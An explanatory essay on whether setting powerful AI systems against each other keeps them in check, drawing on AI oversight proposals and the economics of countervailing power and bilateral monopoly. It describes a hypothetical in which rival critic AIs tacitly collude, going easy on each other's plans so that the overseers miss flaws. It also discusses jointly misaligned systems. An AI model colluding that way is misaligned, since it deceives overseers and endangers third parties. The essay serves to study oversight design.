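# Does balancing powerful AI systems against each other keep them in check?

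## What balancing AI systems against each other means

Balancing AI systems against each other is a proposed safety strategy in which several powerful systems compete, bargain or inspect each other's work, so that none can dominate or deceive people unopposed. Its advocates prefer this to relying on one trustworthy system. The idea comes from arrangements people already use on one another, such as rival firms, opposing lawyers, a legislature and a court, or a company and its auditor. Much of its appeal is that it seems not to require proof that any single system is safe. Whom it would protect is an open question, because two parties can restrain each other very well and still harm everyone else.

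Suppose a town council needs a new waterworks. One company's AI system draws up the plan, and the council pays a rival company for a second system whose only job is to find fault with that plan. The councillor who must sign knows less about pumps and aquifers than either system does, and can do little more than read the objections and the replies. If the second system searches hard, the councillor learns of flaws that no human on the council would have found, but otherwise gets only a second reassuring document about a plan that hasn't been carefully checked.

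Office software already contains a mild version of this. In March 2026 Microsoft added a feature called Critique to Researcher, the part of its Copilot assistant that writes long reports. According to Microsoft's instructions for users, GPT, from the AI company OpenAI, drafts the report, and Claude, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reviews it. Microsoft tried the pair on 100 research tasks and published the scores in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026). The pair outscored Researcher running on a single model by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The gains were statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas. These results call for caution, partly because another AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, did the grading, but more because neither model had an incentive to produce a bad report. The test therefore measured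 how well one system catches another's honest mistakes and didn't cover a drafting system that is trying to hide something.

In economists' terms, the council in the waterworks story is a *principal*, the person or body on whose behalf an agent should act. An *agent* is a person or AI system that acts for a principal, so both systems here are the council's agents. (The narrower term "AI agent" means an AI system that takes actions rather than only answering.) A *third party* is someone who takes no part in the contest between the opposed powers but is affected by it, like the families who will drink the water. A *misaligned AI* pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The council hopes that if the planner is misaligned, the critic will have no reason to cover for it.

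### Across a society, or inside one organisation

The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the investor Sam Altman gave an early public statement of the strategy's society-wide form when they launched OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015. The journalist Steven Levy interviewed them for *How Elon Musk and Y Combinator Plan to Stop Computers From Taking Over* (2015). Musk described two schools of thought, one favoring many AIs and the other a small number, and said, "We think probably many is good." Levy asked whether OpenAI's freely available work would empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". He thought a single AI far stronger than everything else would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it.

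That answer combines two dangers, a misaligned system and an obedient system with a bad owner. Altman mentioned both again in a 2023 blog post that Fortune (2023) quoted, describing them as a misaligned superintelligence and an autocratic regime with a decisive lead. Many AIs controlled by mostly decent people might well restrain a bad owner. They would protect much less against misalignment if the fault lies in how everybody builds these systems, since most of them would then share it.

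Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a blog essay that reprinted the exchange within days, objected that asking who will "use" a powerful AI presupposes that somebody can control it. It also argued that publishing the research would let the most careless developer switch on a powerful AI first, while careful developers were still testing theirs. The essay conceded that OpenAI's plan makes sense if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, because many roughly equal systems would then exist and the remaining worry would be who owns them. If ability jumped suddenly, there would be no time for many comparable systems to be built. Several developers are near the frontier today, which supports Altman's position on speed. The objection about control does not depend on speed, however, and adding more systems does not answer it.

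The argument has many current defenders. Musk, by 2023 the head of a new AI company, xAI, warned against "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI", Fortune reported. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, expects powerful systems to check one another much as computer-security teams share fixes, according to Ticong (2025), in *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*. The science-fiction writer David Brin (2026) wants a diversity of AI types "wide enough to check on each other", and told Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026) that every AI agent should carry a digital licence so that someone can hold it to account. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a related argument from defenders of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They say that bad people will get such models whatever the law says, and that good people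 can use them in self-defence.

The most detailed version is *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind. The paper starts from the possibility that artificial general intelligence, the ability to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear in a network of narrower agents that trade skills. Under its proposal, those agents would deal with one another in markets walled off from the open internet and the real financial system, with audits, reputations and human checks on whatever leaves the markets. Market design is one of four layers of defence, along with the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The researchers expect these defences to hold only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons.

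The waterworks is an example of the strategy's other form, in which one organisation sets several systems against each other and makes the decisions itself. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, published in AI Prospects, the engineer Eric Drexler proposes that some systems suggest plans and others criticise them, while people choose. *AgentCity* (2026) applies constitutional design to an economy of AI agents, in which the agents make the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans adjudicate. Agents may set budgets and deadlines, but only people can change how the platform rates them. If the human adjudicators ignore a warning, the suspect work is automatically frozen. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) similarly argues that if safety is built into the shared infrastructure, no agent gains an advantage by cutting corners.

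A common objection to both forms is that many interacting AIs have more points of failure and are harder to oversee than one well-aligned system. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) traces this objection to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and replies that one system is a single point of failure, with no backup if its alignment is subtly wrong. Both points seem true, and which matters more depends on whether the failures of many systems cancel out or add up. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats the alignment of each system as "an absolute prerequisite", though probably not a sufficient one, and calls playing AIs against each other difficult to formalise. On that view, balancing can only supplement alignment. Drexler makes the stronger claim that a safe system can be built from parts nobody trusts.

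### What "in check" can mean

People who say that rival AIs would keep each other in check may mean that no system dominates, that third parties come to no harm, or that each system stays faithful to its principal and does the job it was given. Musk's remark about a unipolar world concerns only dominance, while Altman's Dr. Evil is a threat to third parties. The councillor needs the systems to be faithful, above all the critic.

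The other two protections can fail even when neither system dominates. Suppose the two companies' systems meet in dozens of towns, sometimes as planner and sometimes as critic, and their makers adjust them according to which reviews lead to renewed contracts. A system that harshly criticizes its rival's plan in March gets the same treatment in April, while a lenient one is treated leniently in return. After a while, both raise small objections and leave out large ones. Neither system has overpowered the other, and both makers keep their market share. But the council has paid for a search for flaws that neither system carried out, and the families drink water from a plant with a flaw that either could have pointed out.

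Competing companies sometimes collude instead of keeping each other in check. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros for a long-running cartel that coordinated prices, a case that Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) recount in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. MAN, Daimler, Iveco and Volvo/Renault all took part. No single maker dominated the market, but that didn't protect buyers. The managers may even have served their shareholders faithfully while the cartel lasted, in which case their faithfulness didn't keep third parties safe either. Similarly, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that AI agents that each serve their own principal well can still end up in conflict when the principals' interests diverge.

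The truck makers and the two lenient critics were colluding. *Collusion* is cooperation, at others' expense, between parties that ought to compete with or check each other. It is *explicit* if the parties agree to it, as in a cartel, and *tacit* if it arises without an agreement. For example, two petrol stations on the same road collude tacitly when both stop cutting prices because each has found that the other matches any cut by noon.

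The distinction is harder to draw with AI. Hammond and colleagues base it on whether the parties communicate, which they expect to be hard to judge in systems whose communication may look nothing like human conversation. It is also hard to say that simple pricing software intends to collude. Hammond and colleagues include a case with no close parallel in the truck industry, in which the systems are jointly misaligned because their interests already coincide and their cooperation harms people. This case is a problem for the whole strategy of balancing AI systems against each other. Regulators can break up a cartel by rewarding members who betray it, because the members can still gain at each other's expense. Two systems with the same goals have no such conflict to exploit, even if their owners call them opponents.

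### Four relations between opposed powers

How collusion pays, and who loses by it, depends on how the opposed powers stand to one another.

- *Rivals for the same customers.* A dissatisfied customer can leave one for the other, and the threat restrains both. Companies that sell AI assistants are in this position. Rivals collude by agreeing, or just learning, not to compete. Three French mobile operators kept low-cost plans off the market, Idowu and colleagues report, until a fourth operator entered in 2012 and forced them to offer some.

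- *Opposite sides of a bargain.* Each side's protection is its ability to refuse. The protection is lopsided under *monopoly*, where a market has one seller, and under *monopsony*, where it has one buyer. AI agents haggling for a shop and a shopper stand in this relation. A deal that suits both sides may still hurt somebody who was not at the table.

- *Holders of separate vetoes.* Nothing happens until every holder consents, as when a bill must pass two chambers. A citizen who dislikes one chamber cannot take the bill to the other, so this differs sharply from having two shops to choose from. An AI version would require two independently built systems to approve an action before a machine carries it out. Vetoes stop good actions as readily as bad ones, and each holder can demand something for its consent.

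- *Inspector and inspected.* One party acts, and the other examines the work and reports to a principal. The auditor, the waterworks critic and Claude in Microsoft's Critique are all inspectors. An inspector may have no power except that people believe its reports, which gives the inspected party a reason to buy its silence.

Real arrangements mix these. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers, and in Critique a model from one reviews the work of a model from the other. Commercial rivalry might make the review stricter, or more lenient if each company expects that the other's model will eventually review drafts from its own.

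### How many powers there are, and why human institutions are evidence

Only a few developers build the most capable, or "frontier", AI systems. A fair count is three leading American companies, with Chinese developers as further competitors. In 2026 the White House sent its draft framework for testing frontier models to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*. Konwinski, who wants an open research commons as a counterweight, also describes a frontier in the hands of "a handful of private companies" in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026). By July 2026, Chinese developers' open models were strong enough that Washington was debating whether to restrict them, as Axios reported in *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026).

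Software is easy to copy, as Hammond and colleagues note, so a developer can spread the cost of one training run over millions of AI agents. A million agents that run on three underlying models may give little more than three independent answers to a hard question, because copies of the same model miss the same things.

The number of developers also affects how likely collusion is. Idowu and colleagues draw on economic research to list the conditions that favour it: few actors who meet repeatedly and can observe each other, large shared gains, high barriers to newcomers, a way to detect and punish cheating, and weak outside monitoring. The frontier AI industry has few developers, enormous stakes and high entry costs. Collusion between AI systems is a separate question from collusion between their developers, but the list applies to both.

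Nothing on that list is unique to humans, which is the main reason evidence about firms, governments and auditors bears on AI. The underlying models apply to any parties that pursue goals and respond to what the others do. Advocates of balancing also base their case on human institutions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* argues that what organises unpredictable people into enterprises can organise AI agents. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) models its proposals on market competition, judicial review and federalism. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) calls reciprocal competition "the only method that ever tamed human predators". Anyone who argues from these institutions' successes must also consider their failures. Direct evidence on AI is also thin. Hammond and colleagues found that most research on AI collusion was either speculative or confined to simple settings.

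The analogy with human institutions is weak in places. A fine or a ban can deter a truck maker because the company will still exist next year. But in an example from Idowu and colleagues, a developer can alter a sanctioned "Model A" by one per cent and release it as "Model A.1" with a clean record. Investigators can trace a human cartel to the people who made the decisions, but tracing collusive behaviour to particular parts of a neural network is extremely hard. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI agents can exchange information at very high bandwidth and may be copies of one base model, both of which make it easier for them to act together. Other differences make AI systems easier for humans to control. Drexler's proposal relies on controls roughly like wiping an auditor's memory between audits or deciding everything the auditor will ever read, which no company can do to a human auditor.

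## Countervailing power and bilateral monopoly in theory

The classic economic argument that opposing powers protect the public comes from the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith. His 1952 book *American Capitalism* introduced the term *countervailing power* for market power on one side of a trade that develops in opposition to market power on the other side and restrains it. Galbraith (2001) reprinted the central chapter in *The Essential Galbraith* with some rewording, and admitted in a new introduction that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

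According to textbooks of the time, competition from other sellers kept each seller in check. If one textile mill overcharged, its customers went to another. Galbraith thought this restraint had weakened across much of American industry, because three or four giant firms could share a market and tacitly avoid competing on price. Yet those firms did not seem to have unchecked power over Americans. Galbraith looked for the reason on the other side of the market, among the firms' customers, suppliers and workers.

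### Galbraith's argument

The argument has three steps. Concentrated power on one side of a market causes power to develop on the other side. The new power then restrains the old one, and the public receives at least part of the gain.

Galbraith argued that a firm's economic power gives others an incentive to build power of their own. A firm with monopoly power makes unusually high profits at the expense of those who deal with it. They have reason to organise, both to defend themselves and to win a share of those profits if they become strong enough. Galbraith's main example was steel. As late as the early 1920s, American steelworkers worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. They usually couldn't move, whereas a customer who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere. Galbraith attributed the steelworkers'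 union more to the power of the steel companies than to the talent of any organiser.

American farming fits the theory. Most farmers had little power over their workers and no monopoly profits worth sharing, and agriculture had no significant union. In California, where large farmers did have such power, workers repeatedly tried to organise. Coal mining and clothing fit the theory less well, because workers there built strong unions against weak employers. Galbraith's explanation was that these unions had taken over the job of regulating prices, which the competing employers could not do for themselves. House builders often allied with one another, with unions and with local politicians to protect prices, but they never gained power over their suppliers, and each kept buying materials in small lots at high cost. Power on one side of a market therefore does not always produce power on the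 other, and Galbraith thought governments could properly help the weaker side to organise.

Large retailers show how countervailing power restrains the market power of suppliers. A chain store can threaten to make a product itself, or offer one supplier all its business in return for a lower price. More often, according to Galbraith, it keeps suppliers unsure of its future orders. A manufacturer that has planned its production around one chain's orders loses heavily if those orders go elsewhere, and fear of that loss is enough to bring the price down.

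*Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) surveys several reasons later economists have given for why size helps a buyer. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to produce the good itself, and a supplier that loses a large order may struggle to sell so many goods elsewhere. Snyder's own contribution concerns suppliers that collude. If one undercuts the others to win an order, a price war follows. A corner shop's order is hardly worth that, but a national chain's might be, so the suppliers have to charge the chain less to remove the temptation. The large buyer gains here by making collusion harder to sustain, which requires that it have more than one supplier. Studies of the drug and hospital markets found discounts for size only where suppliers competed.

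The gain also has to reach the public. Galbraith argued that retailers use their power "by proxy" for shoppers, much as Scandinavian consumer cooperatives did openly. It takes little money or talent to open a shop, and a large retailer attracts customers mainly with low prices. A chain that kept its discounts for itself would therefore lose business to rivals and newcomers.

Critics noticed that this last step brings back the competition that countervailing power was supposed to replace. Galbraith conceded the point in a paper to the American Economic Association in December 1953. His book had attributed the lower prices to how costs behave in retailing, while the critics attributed them to retailing still being competitive, and he wrote, "I suspect they are right." *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power* (Vance, 1954), a hostile Marxist essay, quotes the paper at length.

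### Stigler's objection, and the exception for inflation

At the same meeting, the economist George Stigler raised the more basic objection that Galbraith had not explained why powerful buyers facing powerful sellers should "eliminate, and not merely redistribute, monopoly gains" (quoted in Vance). Suppose a monopoly overcharges the public by a million dollars a year, and a powerful trading partner forces it to hand over half of that. The two now split the gain, but the public still pays the extra million.

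Galbraith's account of why the second power arises strengthens this objection. If people organise partly to share in monopoly profits, they gain an interest in those profits continuing. A union that has won part of a steel company's monopoly profit in higher wages does not obviously want cheaper steel.

Galbraith replied by questioning the test. In the 1953 paper, he said his book had not made clear whether he was judging countervailing power by consumer welfare or by the reduction of social tension, and that the second was the critical test. He thought higher prices for coal or clothing were a small cost for order in the coalfields and an end to destitution in the sweatshops. He may well be right, but he is defending countervailing power as a way to keep the peace between the two sides, and he accepts that people outside the bargain may pay higher prices as a result.

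The book had already made one large exception for inflation. A strong buyer's main leverage is the threat to take its business elsewhere, which is worth little when the seller has other customers waiting. Galbraith wrote that in such conditions countervailing power "does not function at all as a restraint on market power". He went further in a passage of the original edition that Vance quotes, arguing that when demand is strong enough, a union and an employer have no real conflict of interest, because they can agree on higher wages and recover the cost through higher prices. The buyer's best hope may be "to form a coalition with the seller". Galbraith even welcomed the occasional strike, because it suggested that the two sides could not easily pass the cost of a settlement to somebody else.

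That reasoning applies well beyond inflation. Two opponents bargain hard over a cost when one of them must bear it, but they have much less reason to do so when a third party will bear it instead.

### One seller and one buyer

Stigler also complained that Galbraith's view contradicted the theory of *bilateral monopoly*, a market with a single seller and a single buyer. Galbraith disliked the comparison. Bilateral monopoly in the textbooks arises by accident, whereas countervailing power arises in response to the power it opposes, and in practice a strong buyer can often play several sellers off against each other. Still, a market with one seller and one buyer is the simplest case for seeing what happens to the customer. Toxvaerd's *Bilateral Monopoly Revisited* brings the main versions of the theory together in one model.

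Suppose an island has one dairy and one shop. The dairy sells milk to the shop, and the shop sells it to the islanders, who cannot get milk anywhere else. To sell *q* crates a day, the shop must charge 100 − *q* dollars a crate, so 10 crates sell at $90 each and 40 crates at $60. Producing *q* crates costs the dairy 20*q* + 0.5*q*² dollars. Each further crate costs about 20 + *q* dollars, which rises with output because a larger herd has to graze on poorer land. The shop's only cost is what it pays the dairy.

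For the island as a whole, another crate is worth producing as long as some islander values it more than it costs to make. The value and cost of the last crate are equal when 100 − *q* = 20 + *q*, which gives 40 crates and a price of $60. This is the social optimum, and the other prices can be compared with it.

Now let the dairy dictate the wholesale price *w*, while the shop decides how much to order. To sell one more crate, the shop has to lower its price on all the others, so its revenue rises by only 100 − 2*q*. It orders until that extra revenue has fallen to *w*. The dairy can predict this, so it knows that selling *q* crates means charging 100 − 2*q* for each. Its profit is:

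(100 − 2*q*)*q* − 20*q* − 0.5*q*² = 80*q* − 2.5*q*²

This is largest where 80 = 5*q*, at 16 crates. The wholesale price is then $68 and the islanders pay $84. The dairy makes $640 a day and the shop makes $256.

The islanders pay so much because of *double marginalization*, in which two firms in one supply chain each add a monopoly markup and customers pay more than a single monopolist would charge. The sixteenth crate costs the dairy about $36 to produce. The dairy adds $32, and the shop adds another $16. Neither firm takes into account that its own markup reduces the other's sales. Toxvaerd credits the economist Joseph Spengler with first setting out this problem, in 1950.

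Countervailing power ought to help here, so suppose the shop becomes strong enough to dictate the wholesale price, while the dairy decides how much to supply. The dairy produces until the next crate costs as much as the shop pays, so the shop must offer 20 + *q* to get *q* crates. Its profit is:

(100 − *q*)*q* − (20 + *q*)*q* = 80*q* − 2*q*²

The shop does best at 20 crates, with a wholesale price of $40 and a shop price of $80. Its profit rises to $800, and the dairy's falls to $200. The wholesale price has dropped by $28 per crate, but the islanders pay only $4 less. The shop now has its own reason to keep sales low, because buying more milk would raise the wholesale price on every crate it buys.

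Even that small saving depends on how steeply the dairy's costs rise. If they rise more steeply, at 20*q* + 2*q*², the islanders pay $90 when the dairy dictates the wholesale price and $92 when the shop does. The steeper the dairy's costs, the more the shop can lower the wholesale price by buying less. Toxvaerd concludes more generally that buyer power may bring output closer to the efficient level but need not.

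Finally, suppose the two firms stop dictating and settle the price and the quantity together. They now have a reason to choose the quantity that gives them the largest *joint profit*, their total gain before they divide it:

(100 − *q*)*q* − 20*q* − 0.5*q*² = 80*q* − 1.5*q*²

That happens where 80 = 3*q*, at 26.67 crates, and the islanders pay $73.33 a crate. Joint profit is $1,066.67, compared with $896 when the dairy dictated the price and $1,000 when the shop did. The wholesale price can be anything from $33.33, where the dairy breaks even, to $73.33, where the shop does. Bargaining strength determines where in that range the price falls, but it doesn't affect what the islanders pay. In this version, then, Stigler is exactly right, and power only moves the monopoly profit from one firm to the other.

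The islanders nevertheless do better when the firms agree than when either dictates to the other. Agreement among truck makers raised prices because buyers could otherwise have switched makers. The islanders cannot switch between the dairy and the shop because they need both for every crate of milk, so they pay whatever each firm adds to the price. Citizens who need permits from several officials face the same problem if each official sets a bribe independently.

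The agreement still leaves the price at $73.33, which is what a single monopolist that owned both the dairy and the shop would charge. That is well above the $60 that would be best for the island.

In the model, the firms may fight even though both could gain by agreeing, because a single price per crate both determines how much milk the shop sells and divides the profit. A two-part contract can separate the two. For instance, the shop could pay the dairy's production costs plus a fixed sum, and the firms would then haggle only over the fixed sum. Some economists have criticised the dictated-price versions for assuming that one of two monopolists accepts the other's price, as a firm with competitors would. Toxvaerd sees little basis for the suggestion in many textbooks that real bargaining ends somewhere between the two dictated outcomes. The example supports this view, since the firms' agreed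 price of $73.33 does not lie between $80 and $84.

### What the two sides bargain over

Many real bargains settle some terms and leave others open. For example, a union and an employer may agree on a wage but leave the employer to decide how many people to hire. In Toxvaerd's model, the two firms negotiate the wholesale price, and then one of them chooses the quantity.

In the first case, the shop chooses the quantity. If the dairy has all the power over the wholesale price, the islanders pay $84, as before. If the shop has all that power instead, it pushes the wholesale price down until the dairy only just covers its costs, which average 20 + 0.5*q* per crate. The shop still orders until the extra revenue from one more crate, 100 − 2*q*, equals the wholesale price. Setting 100 − 2*q* = 20 + 0.5*q* gives 32 crates, a wholesale price of $36 and a shop price of $68.

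So the islanders are better off under an overwhelmingly strong shop than when the two firms maximise their profits together. The shop makes $1,024. It could have made $1,066.67 by selling less, but it can't promise to do so. The higher profit requires a wholesale price of $33.33 and an order of 26.67 crates. Once the shop had secured that price, however, it would want to order 33.33 crates, which would cost the dairy an average of $36.67 each to produce, so the dairy would refuse the price. The shop therefore earns less because it is free to choose its own order, and the islanders get cheaper milk.

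If the dairy chooses the quantity, bargaining power has the opposite effect. A dairy with all the power over the wholesale price would like to charge a lot and supply little, but at a high wholesale price it would want to deliver more milk than the shop could sell without a loss. The highest price the shop can accept is $60, at which the dairy delivers 40 crates and the islanders pay $60, which is the social optimum. As the shop gains power, it forces the wholesale price down and the dairy produces less. When the shop has all the power, the wholesale price is $40 and the islanders pay $80.

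| Who decides what | Crates | Wholesale price | Islanders pay | Dairy's profit | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy dictates wholesale price, shop chooses quantity | 16 | $68 | $84 | $640 | $256 |
| Shop dictates wholesale price, dairy chooses quantity | 20 | $40 | $80 | $200 | $800 |
| Firms settle price and quantity together | 26.67 | $33.33 to $73.33 | $73.33 | $1,066.67 between them | |
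| Shop has all power over wholesale price and chooses quantity | 32 | $36 | $68 | $0 | $1,024 |
| Dairy has all power over wholesale price and chooses quantity | 40 | $60 | $60 | $800 | $0 |

Between these extremes, Toxvaerd uses the standard Nash bargaining rule, with the shop holding a share γ of the bargaining power and the dairy holding 1 − γ. If the shop chooses the quantity, the islanders pay 84 − 16γ dollars, which falls as the shop grows stronger. If the dairy chooses it, they pay 60 + 20γ, which rises. If the firms settle price and quantity together, the islanders pay $73.33 whatever γ is. The wholesale price falls in all three cases as the shop grows stronger, so someone who watched only that price would conclude each time that countervailing power was working.

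The best results for the islanders also look fragile. They arise when the stronger firm has no way to fix the quantity in the contract, and it would usually like to find one. In this example, the shop prefers to settle price and quantity together whenever it holds more than two-thirds of the bargaining power. As the economist Lawrence Fouraker pointed out in 1957, a truly dominant firm would offer the other a complete, take-it-or-leave-it contract. The islanders would then be back at $73.33.

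### Passing the gain on

The islanders benefit from the shop's wholesale discounts even though it is a monopoly, whereas Galbraith's critics thought that shoppers benefit from a retailer's discounts only because retailers compete. When the shop chooses the quantity, its price is halfway between $100 and the wholesale price, so the islanders receive half of any cut in the wholesale price. Competition increases their share. With two equal shops that each decide how much to sell, the islanders receive two-thirds of the cut, and with five shops, five-sixths.

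The form of the discount matters too. If the dairy charges less per crate, the shop earns more on each extra crate it sells, so even a monopolist that cares only about profit lowers its own price somewhat to sell more. If the dairy instead sends a cheque at the end of the year, and the amount doesn't depend on sales, the profit on each extra crate stays the same and the shop has no reason to lower its price.

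A harder problem is that the competition that passes gains on can also destroy the power that won them. Toxvaerd extends the model to several shops that keep the right to set the wholesale price while the dairy decides how much to supply. In the island example the extension gives these results:

| Number of shops | Wholesale price | Islanders pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $80 |
| 2 | $46.67 | $73.33 |
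| 5 | $53.33 | $66.67 |
| Very many | $60 | $60 |

With more shops, the dairy gets a better price and the islanders get cheaper milk. The shops' profits shrink, because no shop can hold down the wholesale price by buying less when the others would buy more. Reading the table from the bottom up shows the effect of mergers. If five shops became one, the new company would force the dairy's price down by $13.33 a crate, but the islanders would pay $13.33 more.

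This is why economists distrust the claim that retailers should merge to stand up to powerful suppliers. Dobson and Waterson (1997), von Ungern-Sternberg (1996) and Chen (2003) studied models in which the buyers also compete with one another for customers. According to Snyder, this work suggests that more countervailing power can raise consumer prices, lower social welfare, or both. But Mills (2013), in *Countervailing Power and Chain Stores*, restores some neglected parts of Galbraith's argument in a model of a large chain store, and finds that the concessions the store wins may lower consumer prices. Galbraith's retailers had many competitors and could expect more to arrive, and his argument is much weaker for a powerful buyer without such competition.

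### When neither side knows the other's limit

In all these calculations, each firm knows the other's costs and revenues, so the two can always find the most profitable deal, and bargaining power affects only how they share the profit. The economists Simon Loertscher and Leslie Marx think this misses much of what happens in real negotiations. In *Incomplete-Information Models for Industrial Organization* (2021), they point to a study of 25 million negotiations on eBay, about 55 per cent of which ended without a deal.

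Private information can explain such failures. Suppose a seller's cost for a good and a buyer's valuation of it are each somewhere between $0 and $100, and each party knows only their own figure. They ought to trade whenever the buyer's valuation is higher than the seller's cost. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they will, as long as both are free to walk away and no outsider puts in money. The theorem covers auctions, mediators and any sequence of offers.

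Both parties gain by lying, the seller by overstating the cost and the buyer by understating the value. To remove this incentive, a procedure has to reward each of them with roughly the whole gain from the trade, since the trade needs both of them. If the cost is $40 and the value is $60, the trade creates a gain of only $20, but the two rewards total $40. Without a subsidy, the procedure has to let some worthwhile trades fail.

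How many worthwhile trades fail depends on bargaining power. Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any figure between $0 and $100. If the parties have equal power, the best procedure lets them trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $25. This captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains. A seller with all the power names a price halfway between the cost and $100. A seller with a cost of $40 therefore asks for $70, and loses every buyer who would have paid between $40 and $70. Pricing this way captures only 75 per cent of the possible gains. A buyer with all the power causes the same loss by offering too little.

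This gives Galbraith a defence against Stigler that was not available in 1953. When information is private, shifting power from a dominant side to a weak one can create gains as well as redistribute them. Loertscher and Marx develop the point for one buyer and several suppliers in an earlier paper, which they appended to their submission on merger rules, *Comment on the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission* (2020). They find that the total gain is largest when bargaining power is equal. A merger between suppliers that leaves bargaining power unchanged never increases the total, but one that makes bargaining power more equal can.

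The need for equal bargaining power depends on who owns what and on how much the parties already know. Loertscher and Marx (2024), in *Bargaining among partners*, consider two parties who may each own part of an asset, such as partners dividing up a business. If the partners' possible valuations overlap, equal bargaining power is necessary for the asset always to go to the partner who values it more. It isn't sufficient, because initial ownership also matters. In the example with equally likely valuations, each partner must start with between 21 and 79 per cent of the asset. When a seller owns the whole asset and a buyer owns none of it, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result applies, and some trades fail even if the two have equal bargaining power.

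Equal bargaining power matters less when both sides know that a trade would gain them a lot. Suppose the seller's cost is still between $0 and $100, but the buyer's value is between $110 and $210. Two equally strong parties could always trade at a fixed price of $105. An all-powerful seller with a cost of $100 would ask for $155 and lose the sale 45 per cent of the time. But if the buyer's value is between $200 and $300, even that seller does best to ask for $200, which every buyer accepts. Bargaining power then affects only who gets the money, as Stigler said.

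Private information also complicates the lesson of the dairy and the shop, that opponents who join forces may serve customers better. Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from either of two suppliers and always values a part at more than it could cost either of them to make. If the manufacturer merges with one supplier, it will pay the other no more than the part would cost to make in-house. That amount might easily be below the other supplier's cost, and neither side knows for certain whether it is. The merger removes one source of conflict but creates a negotiation that will sometimes fail. Loertscher and Marx conclude that regulators should not presume that such mergers increase the total gain.

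The gains in these models go to the bargaining parties. When the dairy and the shop fail to agree, the islanders go without milk, and they would also benefit from a more equal negotiation. But if a factory and a haulier are negotiating the price of dumping waste in a river, the town downstream is better off when one of them demands too much and the talks collapse.

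## What happened where strong buyers met strong sellers

In 1960 Fouraker and the psychologist Sidney Siegel published a long series of experiments on bilateral monopoly. *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993) describes how a buyer and a seller, who didn't know each other's identity, bargained until they agreed on a price and a quantity. Each had a table showing their own profit from every possible deal, and they earned real money based on the deal they made.

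In some pairs, each bargainer saw only their own table. In others, one person saw both tables, and in others both people did. Pairs with more information more often chose the quantity with the largest joint profit, and also more often chose a price that gave them equal profits. Better information helped the bargainers find the best deal for themselves, but as with the dairy and the shop, that need not be the best deal for customers.

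Larger stakes had a similar effect. With the first set of tables, many pairs settled slightly above or below the joint-profit quantity. Siegel and Fouraker noticed that these near misses cost very little, and suspected that the pairs didn't think the extra profit was worth the risk of more haggling. When the researchers drew up new tables in which a near miss cost more, the deals clustered much more tightly around that quantity.

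The equal splits may have come from a wish to be fair, or from each side choosing what it expected the other to choose. In a 1957 experiment that Roth recounts, the economist Thomas Schelling asked 40 people to imagine dividing $100 with a partner they could not talk to. Each had to write down a claim, and neither would get anything if the claims added up to more than $100. Thirty-six people claimed $50, which either motive could explain.

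Another of Schelling's puzzles helps separate these motives. Three people hold the letters A, B and C, and each writes down the three letters in some order. If all the orders match, the person whose letter comes first gets $3, the next gets $2 and the last gets $1. Thirty-three of 40 people wrote ABC, including most of those who held B or C and would have earned more from a different order. People can apparently settle on terms without communicating when one arrangement is obvious to all of them.

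Bargainers also accept an unequal deal when an equal split would reduce their combined earnings enough. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, found that pairs avoided an equal split if another deal would leave one of them better off and neither worse off. Many pairs even chose an unequal deal with a larger total when one of them would have earned more from the equal split.

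The evidence from pairs with private information is weaker. *Artifacts in the Siegel-Fouraker Study of Bargaining and Group Decision Making* argues that such pairs are likely to reach the joint-profit quantity only if they behave like small firms in a competitive market, which take the price as given and choose the quantity that suits them best. On the island, at a wholesale price of $46.67, the dairy would want to deliver 26.67 crates and the shop would want to order the same number. Two firms behaving this way could therefore find the joint-profit quantity without knowing anything about each other's finances. But if either firm hid what it really wanted in the hope of a better price, the pair could easily miss that quantity. In one experiment, the competitive pattern explained about 48 per cent of the variation in players' behaviour.

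### When only the price is on the table

Siegel and Fouraker's pairs settled price and quantity together. In *An Experimental Disposition of Alternative Bilateral Monopoly Models*, Fouraker, Siegel and Harnett (1962) instead gave one side the advantage of naming the price. Theory predicts that such pairs will earn less than the largest possible joint profit, and the results generally supported this. Like the islanders, the customers of such a pair would probably have been better off if the two had cooperated fully.

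*Experimental Investigation of Supplier-Retailer Contracts* examines a similar arrangement, in which a supplier sells to a retailer at a simple wholesale price. Suppliers charged less than theory predicted, and the two sides shared the profit more evenly. However, retailers also ordered less than predicted, and the supply chain as a whole was no more efficient. The retailers' better terms would not have meant more goods on the shelves for their customers.

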